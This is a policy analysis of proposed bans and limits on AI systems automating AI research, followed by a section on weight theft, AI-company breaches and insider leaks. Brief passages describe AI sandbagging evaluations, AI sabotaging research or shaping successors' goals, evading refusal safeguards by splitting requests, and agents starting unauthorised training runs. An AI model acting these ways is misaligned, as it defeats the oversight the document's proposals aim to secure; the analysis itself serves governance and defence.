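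The reply deals with some of the silliest consequences of a literal ban. A tuning program that an engineer wrote by hand is not a found system, so the engineer can keep using it. But the critic is right that this hardly helps with language models, and the rule may still ban older methods. For years, developers have trained chatbots using a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The reward model is a found system, and it plays more than a minor role in improving the chatbot. Few people worried about an intelligence explosion have reward models in mind, so the rule would need an exception for these models.

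But it doesn't follow that every workable version would be too weak. In the simple model, a rule that AI companies only partly obey could still greatly reduce the total if r is near 1. The "major role" test has also become easier to apply to the companies that matter most. When *A Narrow Path* came out, a laboratory could plausibly say that AI merely assisted its programmers. Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, which is hard to call a minor role.

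The same change means the condition would now require those companies to give up much more, which strengthens the objection that it is unpopular. But more of the industry now worries about the loop. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP also lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among those who have said they would support managing the pace. Pacing is much less restrictive than the ban that the "Ban RSI" campaign wants, so not all of these people can be counted as supporters of ControlAI's condition.

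### Approval at every stage

ControlAI has since replaced the "major role" test with wording closer to legal language. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the bill that Alex Sobel took to parliament, makes it a crime to pursue the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

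The offence covers a broad range of work, including choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, managing whole research projects, and designing or making specialised hardware, so it applies to all three of Forethought's loops. It also depends on the company's purpose. A company that trained a model for medicine and found that it could do AI research would not obviously have committed the offence, but one that set out to build an automated researcher might commit it before the system worked.

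The weak point is the definition of "material autonomy". A system meets it only if the system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The Claude agents that designed every experiment in Anthropic's safety project would probably meet this definition. Anthropic could have avoided this by having an employee approve each batch of experiments in advance.

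Whether this would slow the loop depends on how carefully the employee checks. If approval takes five minutes, the work can go on almost as fast as before, which is why Burtsev allows for high χ even with many people involved. ControlAI clearly knows about the problem, because its draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when defining dangerous skills such as hacking, but those words apply only to that section. Repeating them in the section on automated research would be an easy improvement, although a court would still have to decide what counts as more than perfunctory approval.

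### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that sounds like an activity-based ban. He gave CNBC a summary in September 2026 but does not appear to have published the text. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, the bill would ban recursively self-improving models and models that, without human involvement, alter their main goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Companies would have to wait until federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved "the activity".

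The summary of Khanna's bill forbids a kind of model but lets the agency approve an activity. The most natural reading is that a model becomes illegal when it actually improves itself, not when it merely could. A company could then keep a medical model capable of AI research as long as nobody used it for that purpose. But if the final text defines the forbidden models by what they can do, the bill will work much more like the precursor clause in Sanders and Casar's bill.

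The word "self-improve" is a problem under either reading. When Claude helps Anthropic build the next Claude, it improves a different model, so a company's lawyers would surely argue that no model has improved itself. That argument would be even stronger if two companies each used their own model to improve the other's. "AIs improving AIs" avoids this problem because it also covers an AI that improves a different AI.

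Khanna's planned enforcement suits a rule about conduct fairly well. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the new agency, which would also license training and deployment. Employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Stan does not report a separate penalty for running the self-improvement loop. The agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. This focus is sensible, but improvements can also pass between smaller developers.

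Khanna will need a definition that people can apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a different framework for federal AI law because there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, and the framework leaves the government to develop one later with the companies being evaluated. An activity-based ban can partly avoid this problem by listing forbidden tasks, as ControlAI's draft does, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any model improved.

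The same question of wording arises in California. In December 2026 a state senator introduced a package that includes what KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls a temporary moratorium on "self-improving artificial intelligence". The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney as a pause on developing recursive self-improvement "technology", which could mean the models, the research tools around them or the practice of using them. A separate bill by Senator Josh Becker is clearer. It would let the state's emergency services office "restrict the use of AI to automate AI research" if progress threatened security or developers' control of their systems.

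### Restricting the research itself

A law could avoid every dispute about major roles and human approval by forbidding the improvements, whoever makes them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, takes this approach in its draft treaty. Article VIII, *Restricted Research*, covers:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop or use
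- distributed training methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and open it to the body's review. They would have to prevent Banned research at home and could not fund, teach or publish it anywhere. The body could also move the boundary and change the categories. This flexibility is useful in a fast-changing field, but it gives a few officials a great deal of power over science.

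The article applies whether a person or an AI does the research. It restricts a more efficient training algorithm whether Claude or a doctoral student invents it, so a company can't avoid the restriction by adding a human approver. In terms of the simple model, the treaty is meant to stop both the first gain and the r that follows from it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* why MIRI wants such a far-reaching ban. They aim to halt progress before anyone creates a general system that could automate AI research. Their agreement would also prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22, but people could keep using today's AI. A limit on training alone would become weaker every year as algorithms improved, and an activity-based ban wouldn't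 prevent this because human researchers could still improve them.

Still, Article VIII is narrower than "No AIs improving AIs" in one respect. It restricts work on better methods, so it would not obviously cover an AI that does routine engineering with existing ones. When Claude found the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it helped to build a model without improving the general method. Nor would the article clearly cover an AI that produces more training data by a familiar recipe. The treaty relies on its computing limits to stop those uses from leading to much stronger models. A country that copied Article VIII without those limits would still allow much of the work by which AI improves AI.

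This approach would restrict human thought and speech, which an activity-based ban mostly avoids. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this "born secret" doctrine violates the First Amendment. It would be harder to apply the doctrine to AI, because far more people work on machine learning than ever worked on nuclear weapons, and much of what they know is already public.

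This drawback may be worth accepting for someone who thinks, as MIRI does, that progress by people alone is already too dangerous. Someone who worries mainly about the speed of progress has much less reason to accept it, and will find the rule on AI use a better fit.

### An exemption for safety research

Both kinds of ban have to deal with research that might make AI safer. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* argues that it is crucially important to use frontier AI systems for safety work in particular, where they could help people align models, evaluate risks and perhaps restrain dangerous development. If AI speeds up everything except this work, safety will fall behind.

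An exemption would also give companies a good use for the resources that the ban frees. IFP wants policymakers to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. Once an activity passes a threshold, policymakers would encourage companies to move computing power and talent to making automated research safer or spreading existing AI more widely. IFP thinks that under such a policy, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

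Under ControlAI's draft, by contrast, people accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence cannot defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce benefits, that they followed voluntary safety rules, or that the work was an adjunct to other research. Since the draft treats automated AI research as work towards superintelligence, an alignment team that let AI agents run its experiments could not use its good intentions as a defence. This looks harsh, but if doing safety research were a defence, every frontier laboratory could claim it, and most could do so truthfully.

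Good intentions are a poor test of which research to allow because the same result often advances both safety and capabilities. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. It worked, and it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, which brought in money for larger models. Anthropic's study of weak models supervising strong ones is another example. A method that gets good work out of a strong model with poor supervision would help people oversee superhuman systems and also help a company train them.

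Some safety work is easier to separate. AI agents could look for security holes in a finished model, build monitors that watch what it does, or check whether it is hiding something. None of this requires changing the model or how the company trains it. Drafters could therefore exempt automated research whose results don't go into training. But if the agents find that a model lies, the obvious next step is to train a more honest one, and a strict exemption would make people do that without the agents' help. A test that exposes a weakness can also guide capabilities researchers, who may train the next model to do better on it.

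Article VIII allows more because it restricts new training methods only if they would make models more capable or AI more efficient. A method that only made a model more honest would not be restricted. However, few methods have such a narrow effect, and researchers may not know which ones do until they have run the experiments. In doubtful cases, the research could proceed under the Controlled category, with inspectors monitoring it. This would work better if the inspectors understood the research well enough to notice when a safety project was no longer only about safety.

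Becker's bill in California raises the same difficulty, since it could require developers to devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risks. A company facing that requirement would have an incentive to count as much of its ordinary research as possible as safety work, as would a company working under an exemption from a ban. Both kinds of work would also use the same agents, computers and research software, so a laboratory could turn an exempt project into a forbidden one by giving the agents a different goal.

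## Rules that combine a capability threshold with limits on use

Mixed rules restrict only systems above a capability threshold, and only some uses of those systems. This avoids some of the overreach of both capability-based and activity-based bans. For example, a hospital could still use a strong model to read scans, and an engineer could still use a weak program to tune training settings. However, regulators have to measure what a system can do and also find out how people are using it.

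### A line at today's models

The Ban RSI campaign's preferred rule is fairly simple. It would prohibit large AI companies from using AI more powerful than "the AIs they have today" to help with AI research, ideally under an international treaty. Despite the campaign's name, companies could still use today's models to build better ones. The campaign brought roughly a hundred protesters to Anthropic's offices on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public.

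To apply the rule, someone would first have to record how capable today's models are. The campaign suggests using both cost and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Cost presumably matters because a company can run ten times as many copies of an equally capable model if each costs a tenth as much. The measure would work only if companies did not "sandbag", or make their models look weaker than they are.

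Any model above the threshold would need safeguards that stop people from using it for AI research. The campaign compares these to the safeguards against hacking in current models. Developers usually train a model to refuse hacking requests and add a separate program that detects them. The new safeguards would also have to work inside AI companies, since most frontier research happens there.

Finally, testers would attack the safeguards to show that they work, a practice called red-teaming. The campaign does not specify who the testers would be. Outsiders would be more convincing than employees of a company that wants to use its best model.

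An exemption covers monitoring AI and safety research, provided the work is done "in ways that clearly don't make it more powerful". The word "clearly" makes the exemption quite narrow, and would probably exclude work with mixed benefits, such as Anthropic's study of weak models supervising strong ones.

The campaign says that AI progress would continue at its "current brisk pace", and the simple model of the loop shows why that could be true. If companies can't use a new, stronger model for research, its extra ability produces no further improvements, and r falls to zero above the threshold. Companies would keep the help they already get from today's models and lose only the prospect of research getting faster and faster.

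A company could still speed up its research without any model crossing the capability threshold, either by buying more chips to run more copies of a permitted model or by building better tools around it. A threshold that counts the cost of running a model accounts for copies becoming cheaper, but not for a company spending more on them. To hold research at its present speed, the rule would also have to limit how much computing power companies use for automated research.

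The safeguards are harder to build than the comparison with hacking suggests. They are more feasible than the removal of dangerous capabilities that Sanders and Casar want, because the model can keep the skill, but they have to recognise AI research. If an engineer asks a model to speed up some matrix arithmetic, the result could go into a weather forecast or a training run, and the code may look the same in both cases. A company could also split a research project into many requests that each look harmless, and good testers would try this.

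Developers usually add refusals after pretraining, so for a while they have a version of the model without any. They may also need an unrestricted version to test what the model can do. Safeguards on the version that customers use would not cover these internal versions, so a law would also have to control who can use them.

The two parts of the rule also cover different people. The prohibition applies to large AI companies, but safeguards in a model affect everyone who uses it. The strongest models would refuse to help a doctoral student writing a thesis on training methods, though the campaign has not said it wants to stop her. A small company that obtained the weights of a strong model and removed its safeguards, however, might not be breaking the prohibition. The campaign does not say how big a company must be to count as "large".

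### A waiting period for new models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to let companies use their strongest models for AI research, but only after a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping or pausing AI development because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working within the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

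In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's passage on the speed limit. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end is using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years. At the other is what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. He wants a principled line between these extremes and thinks a waiting period is a promising way to draw one.

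Companies would at first have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. A jump in capability would trigger the restriction, which covers a kind of AI research. This part of the plan would not stop the company from using the model for other work during the wait.

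Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself. It has committed not to use "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes that safety and security teams can still use the model during that time, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

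Anthropic's trigger, unlike the proposed law's, doesn't include the word "significantly", so a small advance is enough to start the waiting period. But "the frontier" could mean the best model in the industry rather than Anthropic's own best. In that case, if a competitor were ahead, a new Claude could be much better at AI research than the last one without triggering a wait. Under the proposed law, a company could improve its models in many small steps, none of them "significant", and never have to wait. To prevent this, the law would need to require comparing each model with a fixed earlier one, so that the small steps add up.

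### How much time a wait buys

Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway improvement and a critical level of ability. With one wait per generation, the waits would total 84 days.

The real delay would probably be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, the company does what it could have done in 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays it by 20 days.

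Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might develop. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Lifland, who works on the project, reports similar results for earlier milestones:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
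|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the ban starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, so a law containing the word "significantly" might achieve less. The two analyses are also not independent evidence, because both rely on the same group's forecasting work.

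Still, the proposal seems to fall well short of Amodei's own aim. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier essay, which said that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The initial wait is only four months, so the agency's power to extend it may matter more than its starting length.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. In Lifland's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement may be more valuable for the work done during it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000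 security problems in its internal systems.

A waiting period is most useful when generations of models follow each other quickly. If a generation takes six months, a 60-day wait lengthens it by a third. If automated research cut that to one month, the same wait would triple it. Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. The comparison is fair in that the wait has a much larger effect when automated research starts to accelerate out of control than it does at ordinary speeds.

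However, a delay only slows the loop, because once it ends, a model that could build its successor alone may start doing so unless another part of the law stops it. Amodei's plan would also have government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and would let the government block a model's internal use as well as its release. The waiting period would give the testers time to find any reason to block the model. Where the government lacks that power, as with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the company decides for itself whether the test results are bad enough to wait longer.

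Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a much longer version. Companies could use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training. The rule uses a model's age as a stand-in for its capability, so an inspector could apply it without testing the model, as long as the company kept honest records of when training ended. It would also delay the point when the AI doing the research is capable of sabotaging that research or shaping the next model to share its own goals.

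Lifland and colleagues propose a threshold that rises as models get older, while Ban RSI proposes one that stays fixed. With a fixed threshold, the gap between a company's best model and the best one it may use for research keeps growing. If the permitted model doubled the speed of research and the forbidden one could make it ten times as fast, a company that broke the rule for a month would make as much progress as it would in five months of following it. A rising threshold keeps this gap smaller, which reduces the temptation to cheat. But it lets research speed up every year, which a fixed threshold is meant to prevent.

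### Safeguards that come with capability

A mixed rule can also attach duties to capable systems without forbidding any use. Clymer and colleagues took this approach after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries. They defined two levels of capability and, for each, recommended two safeguards that developers should have ready before reaching that level.

A laboratory reaches the lower level when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. The test for this is a thought experiment: would the laboratory lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents or by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers? If giving up the agents would be worse, it has crossed the threshold. By then:

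- The developer should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe. It should inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, and should not let AI judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.
- It should be able to detect agents that badly misuse computing power, for instance by starting a training run nobody authorised, and have a plan for restricting or shutting them down.

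Anthropic may already be close to this level. If removing the agents would undo the rough doubling of pace that METR found, it would be about as bad as losing half the staff. It might be worse, because if half the staff left, those remaining would each have more computing power. The comparison is rough because METR measured how fast models improve rather than how much employees produce.

The higher level is about speed and danger together. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities, such as the means to kill tens of millions of people, within about a year. They would need no more human help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than a hundred times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues call this "little compute", though a hundred frontier training runs would be beyond almost anyone's budget.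 By this point:

- The developer should rapidly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks that come out of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- Its security should be good enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing its critical software, including the model weights.

Reporting on internal models would give governments information they have lacked. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British government institutes tested models only before their release and had no way to track what companies used internally. Amodei now proposes a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally.

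A developer with all four safeguards in place could still automate its research completely. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to help researchers and officials agree on when each safeguard becomes necessary. They also warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A legislature could turn the thresholds into triggers, but it would have to replace the thought experiment with something an inspector could check, because no company would lay off half its engineers to test whether it had crossed a threshold.

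### Judging the set-up as well as the model

A model that is fairly safe as a programmer's assistant can be much more dangerous if it has the authority to start its own training runs. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson therefore asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

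The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, with the improved version then making further improvements. By that definition, Claude's repair of Anthropic's crashing training jobs was routine development, because it did not make Claude any better at fixing the next fault. If agents changed the training method, trained a model with it and handed the work over to that model, that would meet the definition, and the case for extra safeguards would be strongest in that case.

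A Chinese proposal goes further and sets rules for five grades of set-up. It appeared in July 2026 in a column from the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, republished as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a title that means "When AI starts building itself". The limits rise with the grade:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra restriction.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal has to run in isolation, and the developer has to keep logs.
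3. A system that proposes its own hypotheses and changes the structure of a model gets limited access to resources and has to pass outside tests.
4. A system that does most of the research and development needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. Full RSI without supervision is forbidden in principle, and any experiment with it needs the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

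The column criticises the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by then because they start from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe, and do not break the loop into parts that someone can control. It proposes four "gates" that limit a system's authority to modify itself, control its access to key resources, stop any one system from running the whole loop, and require people to approve every major change before it takes effect.

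The gate that splits the research loop between systems is a useful idea, because a system that both makes a change and judges the result can hide its own mistakes. But drafters would have to define what counts as one system. When Anthropic compared its models' research ideas with those of its employees, a second Claude judged them. Two copies of Claude are separate programs, but they may well miss the same mistakes.

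Some cases are also hard to grade. The Claude agents that designed every experiment in Anthropic's safety project belong in at least the third grade. Whether Anthropic as a whole belongs in the fourth depends on whether writing most of the code counts as doing most of the research.

### The objection that the model still exists

Supporters of a capability-based ban can object that all these rules still allow dangerous models to exist. Under Ban RSI's rule, a company could train a model able to do all of AI research, sell it to millions of customers, and rely on safeguards to keep it from doing that research. If the safeguards failed, or a government repealed the law, automated research could begin almost at once.

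The objection is weaker against the waiting period, since Amodei wants companies to use the model for research eventually. Critics of the waiting period object to the plan's purpose. Häggström had compared AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, and that Amodei was proposing to slow down from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the proposed speed from 50 km/h to 85.

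Lifland would also prefer a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He doubts that a domestic slowdown can provide enough time, because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years and the American lead is far shorter than that. He still supports the waiting period as a first step and thinks companies would learn something from practising it.

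The campaigners behind Ban RSI concede much of the objection. They say a full, coordinated pause would be better than their own rule, and companies should also stop before superhuman AI if nobody yet understands how to align it. They prefer to start earlier because "nobody knows where the edge is". They see a ban on RSI as an easier first step and a bare minimum, and today's level of AI as a simple point that many people can agree on.

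That is a reasonable political argument, and the rule has one advantage over a capability-based ban. It would let people study and use stronger models, including for safety work, while keeping the fastest feedback loop closed off. But it depends heavily on companies keeping control of what they build, and the campaign's own evidence on that is discouraging. To show how easily China could steal American progress, the campaign mentions that a small startup hacked Anthropic's Slack, the company's internal messaging system, in 12 hours. Campaigners use this to argue for slowing down so that companies have time to improve their security, but it is also a reason to worry about a rule that allows ever stronger models in the meantime.

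### Five cases under three rules

The table below compares the rules in particular cases. The strong model in it is a hypothetical system that can do essentially all of AI research and is more powerful than anything in use today. The Narrow Path column covers only ControlAI's condition on AIs improving AIs, because the plan's separate limit on general intelligence might forbid the strong model anyway.

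| Case | Sanders–Casar clause | Narrow Path condition | Ban RSI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public coding assistant able to do AI research | Forbidden | Legal, unless someone gives it a major role in improving AI | Legal if safeguards block AI research |
| The same model tuning a laboratory's next training run | Forbidden, with or without the tuning | Probably forbidden, but "major role" is unclear | Forbidden for a large AI company |
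| A weak program searching for training settings | Probably legal, but unclear if automating any part of research is enough | Legal if a person wrote the program; unclear if it is a trained model | Legal |
| A strong model reserved for alignment research | Forbidden | Unclear whether making AI safer counts as "improving" it | Legal only if the work clearly doesn't make AI more powerful |
| A research-capable model stored unused | Forbidden | Legal | Legal, but unclear whether it needs safeguards in storage |

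It is unclear how ControlAI's condition applies to tuning, because "tuning" covers very different kinds of work. A program that tries a thousand settings and keeps the best one is repeating a simple step. A strong model might instead study why the last run went badly, decide what to change, and stop the next run if the same problem appears. That is most of a research engineer's job, so it is hard to call the model's role minor.

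The example in *A Narrow Path* of a language model training itself gives some guidance on alignment research, because ControlAI makes no exception there for good purposes. Research in which a model trained itself to be more honest would therefore probably break the condition. Using a model only to look for security holes in a finished model would be easier to defend, at least until someone used the findings to train the next version.

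If the strong model were only as capable as today's Claude, the Ban RSI column would change the most. Every case would be legal, including the tuning. The Sanders–Casar column would become uncertain, since the clause may not cover today's models.

Stored models pose a problem for Ban RSI because some safeguards are in the weights and others are not. Training can make a model refuse certain requests, and that safeguard remains in the stored weights. A separate program that screens requests has no effect until the company runs the model through it. If the law required safeguards only when someone used the model, a company could lawfully keep an unprotected copy for years. To prevent that, a drafter would have to add rules about who can open the model file.

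## Whether theft and misuse make a research-capable model dangerous under any licence

Suppose the company with the medical model keeps its promise and never uses it for AI research. A hacker could still copy the model, an employee could sell it, or a government could demand it. Supporters of a capability-based ban can therefore argue that no licence makes a research-capable model safe:

1. A licence binds only the company that holds it.
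2. The ability to do AI research is in the model weights, and anyone with full access to the file can copy it.
3. Whoever has a copy can run the research that the licence forbids.
4. So the danger begins when the company finishes training the model, even if the company never breaks its licence.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and laws against theft will not deter a foreign intelligence service. The third is weaker, because weights do nothing without computers to run them, and AI research needs far more computing power than ordinary use. The conclusion also leaves open how great the danger is. Governments let hospitals keep radioactive material that a terrorist could steal, because they think guards and locks make the risk small enough. The argument therefore depends on how likely theft or misuse is and how much the culprit could do afterwards.

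An outside thief, an insider, a customer, the developer itself or a government could misuse a research-capable model. A defence against one of them often does nothing to stop another.

### How small risks add up

Imagine that five companies each hold a research-capable model, and that each has a 3 per cent chance per year of losing the weights to a thief. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has good data on the real rate. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five companies get through one year without a theft is 0.97^5, or about 86 per cent. Over five years it is 0.97^25, or about 47 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

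1 − 0.97^25 ≈ 53%

Each company could fairly describe its own security as good, and a theft would still be slightly more likely than not. The same formula gives these chances of at least one theft in five years:

| Yearly chance of theft for each holder | 1 holder | 5 holders | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 7% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% | Over 99% |

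Twenty careful holders, each with a 1 per cent risk of having the weights stolen, create more total risk than five holders with a 3 per cent risk each. A licence that let hospitals and universities keep the weights on their own computers would add many holders, and most of them would have weaker security than an AI company.

In practice, the companies' risks are not independent. If all five used the same business software and a flaw in it exposed them all at once, the chance of at least one theft would be closer to the 14 per cent for a single holder, although the thief would get five models. The yearly rate would also change as attackers and defenders improved. It is still right to add up the risk over all holders and years, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, so one theft may be enough to do harm.

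### What it takes to steal the weights

The usual yardstick for weight security comes from the American research organisation RAND. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND (2024) listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the data centre. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods somewhere already. RAND also defined five levels of security by the attackers each would probably stop:

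| Level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

These levels date from 2024, but the 2026 assessments are not reassuring. IFP states that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can steal model weights now and that AI companies cannot prevent it, which puts the companies below Level 4. It expects foreign adversaries to make theft a priority if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Many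 will be outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

These expert judgements describe what attackers could do and do not give a yearly rate, but they make 3 per cent look low for a model that a major state badly wants. RAND estimates that the leading state hackers can each mount more than a hundred operations a year at the level just below their best, and notes that many attempts are more likely to succeed than one.

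The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defenders. The weights take up terabytes, and Level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly twelve days to copy one terabyte, which would give the guards some time to notice.

However, AI helps the attackers. Anthropic's model Mythos is so good at finding security flaws that the company at first withheld it from general release. A US official said that it found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but RAND matched its levels to what hackers could do in 2024. If a criminal gang with a strong model can now do what used to take an intelligence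 agency, a company at Level 3 is less safe than it would have been in 2024.

### Breaches of AI companies

Most of the publicly known incidents involve carelessness or suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed its web traffic. In late March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public by mistake. Five days later it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and developers copied about 512,000 lines within hours, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026). In October police arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging a conference room used by OpenAI's executives.

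The incident that the Ban RSI campaign cites also took place in October. Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic in less than 12 hours. Ban RSI adds that Slack is "where they could have stolen all their algorithmic secrets".

The campaign is right that Cathedral got into Slack. Tangermann (2026), drawing on the Washington Post's account, reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Cathedral reached data including Slack messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers. Anthropic disputes how serious the intrusion was. It told the Post that Cathedral had got into only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, through another firm's business software, after failing for days to break into Anthropic's own. It also said its monitoring detected some of the activity before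 Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic says nobody reached its source code or model weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

The campaign's claim about algorithmic secrets is therefore speculation. Tangermann does not report that the Slack messages Cathedral read included any in which researchers discuss training methods. But the worry behind the claim is reasonable. In a later study on protecting algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind AI progress), RAND explains that these are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A company can lock its weights, which are one large file, in a guarded building, but its researchers have to discuss their methods with each other.

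This matters for the choice of ban because a law against research-capable models would not stop anyone from stealing the methods for making them. But someone who stole the methods would still have to train a model, whereas stolen weights could be used at once.

None of these intruders took a frontier model's weights, which is mild evidence that companies protect the weights better than they protect their sales records. It is much weaker evidence about the most capable states, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of these states' most advanced attacks never become public.

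### Insiders

An insider already has access that an outside thief would have to gain. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and Level 2 security is not designed to stop them.

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who already had permission to use the model. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers under a licence for non-commercial work. Within about a week someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked another model. According to RAND, one of these was clearly, and the other arguably, an irreversible leak of one of the best models of its time. Meta's licence remained legally valid after the leak but had little effect on people who had never signed it.

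Insiders also steal methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a note-taking program and saved it as PDF files. This would not work for terabytes of weights, but it could work for a training recipe, which can fit on a few pages.

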